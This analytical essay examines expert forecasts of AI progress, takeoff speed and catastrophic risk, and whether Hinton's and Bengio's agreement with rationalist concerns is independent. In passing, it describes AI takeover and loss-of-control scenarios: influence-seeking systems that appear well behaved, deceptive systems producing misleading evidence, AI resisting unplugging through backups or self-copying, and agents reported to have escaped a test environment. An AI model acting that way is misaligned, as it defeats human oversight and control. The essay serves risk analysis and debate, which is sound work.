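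LEAP's panellists were also predicting a vote, because the question asked when more than half of them would agree that AGI existed. Experts might keep disagreeing about that for some time after a system met the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute misinterpreted the answers to an earlier question of this kind, which asked what share of the panel would eventually describe progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. An expert who predicts that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" is not giving a 25 per cent chance of rapid progress. The institute revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after a reader explained the error.

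The panel has tended to underestimate near-term AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the post points out that this meant solving five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump was therefore less impressive than the percentages suggest, but the forecast was still about five years too late. The institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

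Much the same happened during the survey of April and May 2026. The institute asked experts to forecast AI's time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year, at 80 per cent reliability instead of the usual 50. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert did not expect the time horizon to reach eight hours until 2030. The Next Web reported in June that the horizon at 50 per cent reliability was doubling every four months. If the 80 per cent horizon grew at the same rate, it would rise from the Mythos preview's level to eight hours in less than six months.

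The experts also disagree widely with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 LEAP question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent.

The panel's low benchmark forecasts are a reason to move its AGI dates earlier, but they don't indicate by how much, because AI companies train their models to do well on benchmarks, while most professional work is harder to specify and check. The errors also don't show that one kind of forecaster deserves more trust. The institute ran a tournament on existential risk in 2022, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of its questions that had answers by mid-2025.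 Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Their near-term records therefore don't help much in choosing between the two groups' tournament estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which Grace and colleagues report as a median of 3 per cent for AI experts and 0.38 per cent for superforecasters.

### Asking the same people about slow and fast progress

LEAP has come closer than the AI Impacts survey to measuring how far concern depends on the speed of AI progress. In May and June 2026, the institute asked panellists to estimate, for two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030, the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of the world's population. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

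| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes this as a roughly fivefold increase. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress was more dangerous because it left less time for policy and society to adapt. But the risk is worrying even if progress is slow, in which case they estimate a one-in-fifty chance of an event that kills more than 800 million people.

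AI reaches the level of the best humans by 2030 in the rapid scenario but not in the slow one. The institute did not specify how quickly AI goes on to surpass people, so the takeoff in the rapid scenario could last three weeks or thirty years. Critics have objected that even LEAP's slowest scenario gives AI impressive abilities by 2030. If they are right, a slower scenario might have produced a bigger contrast.

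### What follows if AI matches top researchers

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about acceleration in a pilot study around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. They recruited ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in machine learning or AI forecasting, whom they called experts.

The forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as tripling in speed if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

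The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent. METR then asked them to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5 per cent, but the superforecasters' rose to 18 per cent. Supposing good scores on day-long research tasks made little difference to either group's forecasts, because many of the forecasters expected AI to reach such scores anyway.

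Neither group thought that a threefold acceleration would probably follow once AI could beat people at month-long research. The experts did consider it more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers altogether, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Even a threefold acceleration would be far from a hard takeoff, since it would turn a thirty-year takeoff into a ten-year one.

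The two groups nearly agreed about acceleration after month-long projects but disagreed about its consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of Covid. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18 per cent, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained when both groups were asked to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform the physical economy. Many superforecasters doubted one or both of those conclusions, citing physical barriers and human intervention.

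So two people can agree about how fast AI research will go and disagree enormously about how dangerous it is. The pilot is weak evidence for anything more precise, because any of its medians could change if two or three people answered differently. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, so the pilot is also not a survey of outside researchers. Bengio and colleagues still cite it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to illustrate expert disagreement about AI research by AI, which indicates that little better evidence exists.

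### Academics and laboratory staff

Interviews can reveal the reasons behind researchers' forecasts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at one of five leading AI companies, which the study calls frontier labs, and four used to. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. The other five worked for other companies or non-profits.

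Twenty of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 of the transcripts include doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, most often a shortage of computing power for experiments. At least 11 of the 25 must therefore have seen a severe risk in automated AI research while also expressing some doubt that it would cause an explosion. The AI Impacts medians cannot show how individuals combine such views.

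The participants' reasons help explain this combination. In 18 interviews, they said automated research would make other AI risks worse, since better AI is better at everything, including causing harm. In 17, they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Neither worry requires progress to keep accelerating, because a single large speed-up would be enough, as Ord also argued. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

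Field and colleagues found that most of the researchers at frontier labs saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would need new concepts to overcome. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even people cannot tell in advance which ideas will. The academics were also more sceptical about explosive growth, and most of the participants who expressed little concern about the risks were academics.

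The split between academics and frontier-lab researchers had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A researcher at a frontier lab thought self-improvement was already happening and was "much more gradual" than the sudden start that people wrongly imagined.

People on each side offered explanations for the other side's views. Lab staff said they had watched AI overcome one supposed barrier after another, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss recursive self-improvement. One academic said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another said that academics used criticism to show they knew a subject. Sceptics replied that AI companies depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Some lab staff acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave universities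 for the labs, which would produce a divide even if neither workplace changed anyone's mind.

The divide seems specific to frontier labs, since it does not appear between academia and industry in general. In the AI Impacts survey, academics and industry researchers both gave a median 5 per cent chance of extinction. In Field's earlier survey, industry researchers were slightly less likely than academics to think that existing methods could produce AGI, and slightly more likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Industry includes people with no inside view of the most advanced models, such as engineers who build recommendation systems for retailers.

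If academics really are more sceptical of fast progress than the people building the systems, Hinton and Bengio are exceptions. Their short timelines, and Bengio's suggestion of a takeoff within months, were closer to the lab staff's views than to the typical academic's in these interviews.

Field and colleagues found seven of their 25 participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", and eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came from recommendations and from contacts made through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. People who had already worked on automated AI research, or knew people worried about it, were therefore more likely to take part, although the interviewers tried to find critics. Spending most of an hour on one risk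 may also have made it seem more urgent. The sample was not random, so the 20 out of 25 can't be read as 80 per cent of AI researchers.

The analysis had problems as well. Field alone drew up the themes and assigned passages to them, so nobody can check whether a second reader would have done the same. The team had Anthropic's Claude classify the transcripts for the charts that sort participants by opinion, including one on how they ranked the risk. With only nine academics and seven current lab staff, reclassifying one person changes a group's share by more than ten percentage points.

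### How much faster, and which tasks first

Two smaller interview studies asked in more detail what automation would do. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked each to imagine that the company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would provide 900 times as much mental labour. Apart from the chips needed to run the copies, the supply of chips would grow only at its usual rate.

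| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Time it would take in the scenario | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 and 30 years | 2, 4–5 and 10 years | 1.5, 2–2.5 and 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 and 10 years | Under 4 months and 3–4 years | 10 and 2.5–3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 and 10 years | 1 and 1–2 years | 3 and 5–10 times |

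None of the researchers estimated that multiplying the labour by 900 would multiply the pace by more than 20. Most said that experiments would still have to wait for computing power. One was glad to hear that others expected this bottleneck, because an explosion driven by software alone "just sounds terrifying".

The estimates differ in how the pace changes over time as well as in size. Researcher 4 expected a very fast start, with three years' progress in under four months, and then something closer to twice the normal pace. Researcher 1 expected a modest start that kept speeding up. In terms of the returns parameter r, Researcher 4's estimate looks like a fizzle and Researcher 1's like a slow explosion, although Researcher 4's would still reach ten years' worth of progress sooner. Neither researcher was estimating r, however, and the scenario left out most of the feedback that an explosion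 depends on, because it fixed the number and speed of the copies and made them exactly as skilled as the people they replaced. Forethought also recruited all five researchers through its interviewers' professional networks, and considers them most representative of people who already expect fast progress.

Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from companies, universities and non-profits for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They disagreed widely about the next five years. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which might automate half or more of their work. Two expected only modest help, and the other four fell in between. One of the eight called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent an extremely optimistic upper limit.

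All eight agreed that engineering tasks such as writing and debugging code would be automated first, but they disagreed mainly about when. Owen showed them sample tasks, such as replacing one component of a model and testing the result, and six said that an AI able to do these alone would automate a substantial share of researchers' hours. Six were also sceptical that AI would manage it soon. Less than two years later, Claude was writing 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, which suggests that the researchers were right about the order of events but that most of them underestimated the pace.

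## Whether the concern needs a sudden jump, short timelines or neither

Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought automated AI research posed a severe risk but doubted it would cause an intelligence explosion. Interviews can show that people hold both beliefs, but not whether the beliefs are consistent. One way to test that is to remove a premise from the argument for concern and check how much of the argument still holds.

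"Concern" covers three claims: that AI could cause a catastrophe, that the chance is substantial, and that people need to act now. Plausibly, short timelines support the call to act now, a fast takeoff leaves less room to correct mistakes, and a catastrophe is possible without either. Williams (2026) similarly argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the main claims of people who expect superintelligence soon each combine a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go. A critic can therefore reject the predicted speed but accept the direction.

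We test whether the concern needs a sudden jump by assuming that progress stays on trend and that takeoff lasts at least several years, which rules out both a discontinuity and a hard takeoff. To test whether it needs short timelines, we assume that human-level AI is several decades away.

### Bengio's formula

In his June 2023 FAQ, Bengio asked readers to put probabilities on four statements, all of which assume that society and its laws stay much as they are.

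- PA is the chance that, within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company could afford.
- PB is the chance that, if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- PC is the chance that, if so, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
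- PD is the chance that existing defences will protect people even then.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The middle factor is the chance that somebody does at least one of the two dangerous things, if the two are independent. Purely as an illustration, suppose that PA is 0.5, PB 0.5, PC 0.3 and PD 0.8. The chance that nobody does either dangerous thing is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, so the chance of at least one is 0.65. The defences fail with probability 0.2, so the product is 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.2, or 6.5 per cent.

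| | PA | PB | PC | PD | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 6.5% |
| Superhuman AI less likely within ten years | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3% |
| Weaker defences | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 16% |
| Both changes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.3% |

The date appears explicitly in PA. Takeoff speed has no term of its own and can enter only through PD, since a sudden jump would give people less time to strengthen their defences. Even that requires a generous reading of PD, which covers existing defences, whereas the main benefit of a slow takeoff is that people can build new ones.

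The drop to 1.3 per cent applies only to AI that arrives within ten years. If the chance of superhuman AI is 10 per cent in this decade and 10 per cent in each later decade that begins without it, the chance over fifty years is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. With the other values unchanged, the risk over fifty years is 5.3 per cent, which reverses most of the drop. A lower PA may therefore postpone the danger without removing much of it. If people used the extra time to improve their defences until PD was 0.95, the fifty-year risk would fall to 1.3 per cent.

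Changing one number at a time also assumes that the others stay fixed, but PD probably falls as PA rises, because people will have had less time to prepare if superhuman AI comes soon. An early date therefore makes catastrophe more likely as well as more urgent to prevent. If a forecaster raises PA from 0.1 to 0.5 and, for that reason, lowers PD from 0.9 to 0.7, the risk rises from 0.65 to 9.75 per cent, which is fifteen times as high, although PA is only five times as high.

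Bengio also suggests a way to reduce the risk that doesn't depend on dates or speed. If a thousandth as many people had access to superhuman AI, he writes, the probability would fall by almost the same factor. This holds if each person with access has the same small, independent chance of causing trouble. The middle factor then falls from 0.65 to about 0.001, and the risk from 6.5 per cent to roughly one in ten thousand. The argument is more convincing for malicious use than for accidents, because the people who kept their access would include the developers, who train and test each new system before anyone else uses it, and a single misaligned system might be enough to cause the harm.

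### Taking away the jump

In the hard takeoff Yudkowsky describes, people would have one chance to get alignment right. A slower takeoff would give them more chances, so anyone who still expects a catastrophe has to explain why people would fail to use them.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) offers two explanations. The first begins with the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can test thousands of ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and see which ones work, but it can't use the same method to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Likewise, a police force can reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging complaints. Machine learning makes people much better at reaching measurable targets, and Christiano expects the gap between those targets and what people care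 about to widen.

For a while people notice and choose better targets. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to reason about, and they have to rely on AI to repair it, again by trial and error towards something measurable. Many people sense that something is wrong, but they are getting richer, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether things are going badly. There may never be a moment when everyone sees that people have lost control.

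Christiano's second explanation is closer to the usual picture of a rogue AI. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, and these would perform well because good performance is a way to gain influence. If developers then select systems that seem well behaved, they reward those best at seeming so. Such systems could be useful for years, while people came to depend on them so heavily that society could not recover if many failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures.

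That catastrophe is sudden, but it does not require a jump in AI's abilities. The change is in how much people depend on the systems, which a graph of test scores would not show. The absence of a discontinuity in capability therefore does not rule out a sudden disaster.

Christiano calls fast takeoff a key risk factor but adds that he is "scared even if we have several years". Several years is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition, so the post is weaker evidence about a takeoff lasting thirty years. Christiano was also describing the most plausible way to fail, and he thought people would more likely than not solve alignment well enough to avoid these outcomes.

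Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also make their case in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming influence-seeking AI. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human work. The second reason is easy to miss because it has always held. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. Even a dictator needs taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and most of the policing, every government could be in that position.

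Kulveit and colleagues object that if the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, people would come to depend on the state for income just as it stopped depending on them for revenue. The companies could also spend some of their AI profits on lobbying against the tax. All this could happen without anyone building a misaligned system or giving an AI a catastrophic instruction, so Bengio's formula leaves this route out. Including it could only raise the total.

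Russell and Andrew Critch described something similar in 2023, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote. They imagined a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to deal with one another because human firms are too slow, and that eventually have no business reason to protect people. The *Science* paper that Bengio, Hinton and Russell co-wrote also warns of people freely handing influence to AI.

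Catastrophe is therefore possible without a sudden jump, but its likelihood is harder to judge. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability, and the last step of their argument is the least supported. People might lose most of their influence and still live comfortably, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. The paper still counts a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, because humanity could no longer choose its future. For extinction to follow, AI systems would also have to outbid people for land, energy and other necessities, and governments would have to let them.

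Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies in them slide towards disaster with hardly any organised opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to disruptive technologies. This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that AI could help governments predict and stop unrest, and that countries that held back would fall behind. But those answers are weaker early in the process, when police forces and armies still consist of people. A slower transition also gives opponents more time to act while opposition still works.

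Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause social upheaval, whether or not the technology ever makes a comparable leap.

### The case for time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make the strongest argument on the other side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely and that methods may sometimes improve suddenly, but they deny that either would transform the world quickly. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change their habits and often their rules. They expect this to take decades.

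Electricity is their main precedent. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits hardly showed in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. It had seemed accurate in testing, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used AI chatbots and similar tools, but for no more than 3.5 per cent of working hours.

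Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness protects people, because AI has to work well in small jobs before anyone trusts it with large ones. If a robot sent to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of a factory. People could also control AI without aligning it perfectly, by auditing it, limiting its permissions and installing automatic cut-offs like those on stock exchanges. Companies may compete by neglecting safety, as American meatpackers and steamboat owners once did, but regulators stopped those industries from doing so by making companies pay for the harm. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has outlasted Uber's unit and Cruise, which had worse safety records.

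The two have since refined the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which explains that slow diffusion supports their view of jobs and growth, while their view of safety depends mainly on control. A reader can therefore accept one view and reject the other. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), they add that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Whether misuse leads to disaster depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The two want governments to improve society's defences instead of restricting AI, but admit that governments have so far done little of this.

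Their view of self-improvement seems to have shifted too. The 2025 guide treats it as a side issue, arguing that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology and that an AI could not remove them by redesigning itself. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was right "unless and until there is some future discontinuity such as through recursive self-improvement". In a later note on Anthropic's figures for automated research, he wrote that people stay in control partly because research still has to pass through them. He thought they could lose that control if research became a fully closed loop with no human step, and suggested that regulators concentrate on that point. He did not think Anthropic was close to an intelligence explosion.

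Christiano and Kulveit's group can worry without assuming a sudden jump, but Narayanan now offers reassurance only on the condition that there isn't one.

### Competition, hidden errors and lock-in

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure to favour well-controlled AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to favour companies that don't insist on human oversight over those that do. Either could be right, depending on how easily a mistake can be traced to its cause. When a self-driving car hits someone, everyone knows whose car it was, and regulators can withdraw the company's licence, but if a recommendation algorithm makes a country angrier over ten years, nobody can be sure what caused it.

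Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss social media as a case where market forces were not enough and regulators were slow. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Nearly all the losses of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear resemble the social media case, and so do Christiano's misleading targets.

A slow takeoff gives people much more time to correct mistakes, but this helps far less when the mistakes are hard to notice. Suppose a society takes one year to notice a mistake and four years to correct it. A 30-year takeoff leaves time for six rounds of correction, a 10-year takeoff leaves time for two, and a three-week takeoff leaves time for none. If the mistake takes 20 years to notice, each round takes 24 years, and even the 30-year takeoff leaves time for only one.

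Competition between countries is harder to regulate than competition between companies, which usually answer to a common government. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that carelessness with AI mostly causes accidents at home, so a government gains little by permitting it. They point out that nuclear weapons led to an arms race but nuclear power did not. However, they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is the largest gap in their case. Armies have strong reasons to remove slow human decisions, and they keep their errors secret. Kulveit and colleagues also think AI would remove safeguards such as soldiers' ability to refuse orders.

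Their claim that risk comes mainly from deployment also looks weaker than it did in 2025. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in 2026 had escaped from a test environment, so the break-ins didn't depend on a hospital or bank adopting the agents first. The incident shows that slow adoption cannot contain every failure, though it doesn't show that AI can escape control for good.

The third reply, about lock-in, is that gradual trust is safe only if people can withdraw it. Bengio cites Oliver Sourbut's list of what might prevent people from unplugging a dangerous AI: it could gain power quickly, gain it unnoticed, have backups, copy itself, or provide services that people could not bear to lose. Only the first is about speed. The last probably gets worse in a slow transition, because people have longer to reorganise their lives around AI and forget how they managed without it. Kulveit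 and colleagues add that companies and students may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, even before it can.

It is uncertain how strong this kind of lock-in would be, and nuclear power is evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that accidents provoked a public backlash that severely limited the industry in many countries, despite its economic promise. However, the public was reacting to accidents that were impossible to miss.

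### Taking away the early date

A catastrophe is still possible if human-level AI doesn't arrive until 2070, because Russell's argument about objectives doesn't depend on when it arrives. The later date would mainly weaken the case for urgency, since the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years would be small. The chance over the century would depend on what people do in the meantime.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today but people remain in charge. They see little use in planning now for what might follow, and would wait until that world arrives, when they expect to be better placed to prepare. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Their example of such a risk is the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent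 chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, rejects this reasoning in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes both setting "speculative" risks aside and not preparing for risks that aren't immediate enough. The asteroid comparison also makes the case for waiting look stronger than it is. Astronomers could safely wait because better measurements were sure to come well before 2032, and an asteroid does not behave differently when someone is watching. With AI, nobody can promise that decisive evidence about misalignment will arrive before the danger does, and a deceptive system might produce misleading evidence.

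As Russell argued, when to start also depends on how long the preparations take, and Bengio's 2024 post allowed years or decades for laws and treaties. If a treaty with working inspections takes 25 years, people preparing for 2070 can begin in 2045. But someone who expects AI in 2070 might still see a one-in-ten chance of it by the early 2050s, and would have to begin now to be ready for that. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that organisations adopt technology slowly supports Bengio on this point. They cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment. Governments that modernise so slowly will presumably take just as long to build the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

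A distant date does change what is worth doing first. Bengio now argues that licensing, reporting and audits suit almost any dangerous technology, though he once agreed with critics who say nobody can write rules for a technology that does not exist. He adds that people proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, decades before the bomb. Measures like these would be a fairly small burden if the danger turned out to be remote. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting who may have powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies, one of the harms they fear most from ordinary AI. So the case for emergency restrictions depends on short timelines far more than the case for starting work does.

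### Taking away both

The scenarios of Christiano and of Kulveit's group could still happen if AI reached human level in 2070 and took another thirty years to go far beyond it, with no break in the trend. They require that AI does most work better than people and that people fail to keep control of important decisions.

It is much harder to say how likely this would be. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress was slow until 2030, but they could assume a jump after 2030, so their figure is not an estimate for a world without one. In such a world, people would have time to correct most visible mistakes, and the remaining danger would come mainly from hidden mistakes and rivalry between governments. The case for concern is real, but weaker than it would be with a jump and an early date.

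Some of the work would still be worth starting now. Kulveit and colleagues want economists to track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and to measure how many major corporate decisions AI makes. These measurements are most useful if they begin while people still make nearly all of those decisions, because later observers will need a baseline.

All of these arguments depend on the premise that very capable AI will gain power over people. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared outcome into two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. They think people can prevent the first step. Most people who worry about superintelligence doubt this, and try to make sure that powerful AI would be safe. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, very capable AI could arrive in 2030, or progress could jump ahead of its trend, without causing the catastrophe that Bengio and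 Russell fear. Bengio partly agrees, though in 2024 he saw companies and governments racing instead of coordinating. He wrote that if they could coordinate perfectly, they would not strictly need to solve alignment, because they could all refrain from experiments that might produce an uncontrolled AGI.

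## What the differences mean for claims of independent agreement

People who warn about AI often present Hinton, Bengio and Russell as outsiders to the rationalist movement who have confirmed its fears. Some critics reply that the movement invented those fears and paid to spread them. Both sides usually make narrower claims when they spell them out.

### Who claims what

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 LessWrong post, says Hinton and Bengio "lent credence to the alignment community as a whole", because critics had long complained that few modern machine-learning experts endorsed it. A friend of the writer had rejected the community's arguments until Hinton spoke up that May. But the post doesn't say that Hinton and Bengio reached their view independently, and it warns against deferring to them much. They backed neural networks when most of the field did not, but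 like nearly everyone else, they failed to predict the progress made in the few years before the post. The writer thinks nobody has the kind of expertise about superintelligence that physicists had about the atomic bomb.

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to expert opinion in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of their book's online supplement. They quote 11 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, and tell readers to treat the researchers' probabilities as "experts throughout the field reporting that we're facing a genuine emergency". This is a claim about danger, and only one of the quotations comes close to a claim about takeoff. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Several of the 11 are also not outsiders. For instance, Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project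 and Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety.

In May 2023, Gary Marcus wrote in Communications of the ACM that he agreed with Hinton about misinformation, misuse and the difficulty of controlling unpredictable machines, and said he had made each of these points "independently". In *AI risks, short-term and long*, he adds that the two still differed on technical details but had "very much converged on a picture in which there is serious risk". This is a better example of convergence than most, because Marcus doubts that larger language models will lead to general intelligence and so had a different reason to worry. But the points they agreed on don't include an intelligence explosion.

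A critical article in Salon (2024) claims that rationalism and effective altruism "initially developed and promoted the doomer narrative". This is roughly right as history, although Turing and Good wrote about the idea earlier. It doesn't settle whether scientists who encountered the idea later judged it for themselves. Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, describes the open letters as part of a "coordinated and well-funded global effort" to persuade lawmakers and the public, but says it is unclear whether Hinton and Bengio share the worldview of Bostrom and Yudkowsky or only their concern about AI.

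David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, goes furthest. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar plot by effective-altruist donors, whom he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Even if he were right about the public, scientists could have formed their opinion independently before donors paid to spread it.

### The same conclusion or a different one

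Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* relied heavily on a rapid leap in capability. Refuting that leap would not refute Russell's argument, which does not depend on it. If outside researchers doubt the leap, or have never considered it, and still think AI could be catastrophic, then the case for concern does not depend on its most disputed premise.

Something similar happened inside the movement. Ben Garfinkel worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he says he no longer finds the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still considers AI safety and governance high-priority research subjects.

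However, removing the leap also changes the conclusion. Bostrom needed it to argue that a catastrophe was likely by default. Without it, people have more chances to correct their mistakes, so the remaining argument supports a lower probability of catastrophe unless there is some other reason to expect people to miss those chances. The scientists' own figures vary accordingly. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Bengio at around 20 per cent in 2023 and Hinton at more than 50 per cent in 2024. Hinton described Yudkowsky as 99.999 per cent confident, but Yudkowsky and Soares corrected him in a footnote, saying that this would be "an insane degree of confidence".

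Someone can therefore cite Bengio and Hinton for the claim that the danger is far too large to ignore, but not for the claim that AI will go from human level to overwhelming power overnight, which neither has predicted. The nearest either has come on his own is Bengio's "possibly in a matter of months", from 2024, which is an argument about what could happen. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and their colleagues write in *Science* that researchers lack consensus about how exactly extreme risks arise and how to manage them.

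Keeping a conclusion after dropping the original reasons for it can be a bad sign, since people who are attached to a belief tend to find new arguments when the old ones fail. This concern applies more to Yudkowsky than to Bengio. Yudkowsky has expected disaster for about two decades and no longer treats an intelligence explosion as a premise, though he can fairly reply that the AI's goals were always the centre of his argument. Bengio had read Russell's argument by 2019 and still thought AI research was on a good course. He changed his mind after seeing new evidence.

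### Three reports or one

The new evidence was much the same for everyone. ControlAI's *Extinction from AI*, a page by a group that campaigns against superintelligence, attributes the shift in expert opinion to the release of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. In 2024 Bengio appealed to both ChatGPT and expert authority, saying that most researchers had not expected to see its abilities for decades and that the three most-cited experts in AI were now worried. These are presumably Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Bengio himself. Hinton and Sutskever had worked together on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current AI boom.

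Suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is real, or odds of 1 to 9. Three scientists then say they are alarmed, and each report is three times as likely if the risk is real as if it is not. If the reports are independent, the reader multiplies the odds by three for each of them, which gives 27 to 9, or a probability of 75 per cent. If all three scientists are repeating one observation, the reader multiplies by three only once, which gives 3 to 9, or 25 per cent.

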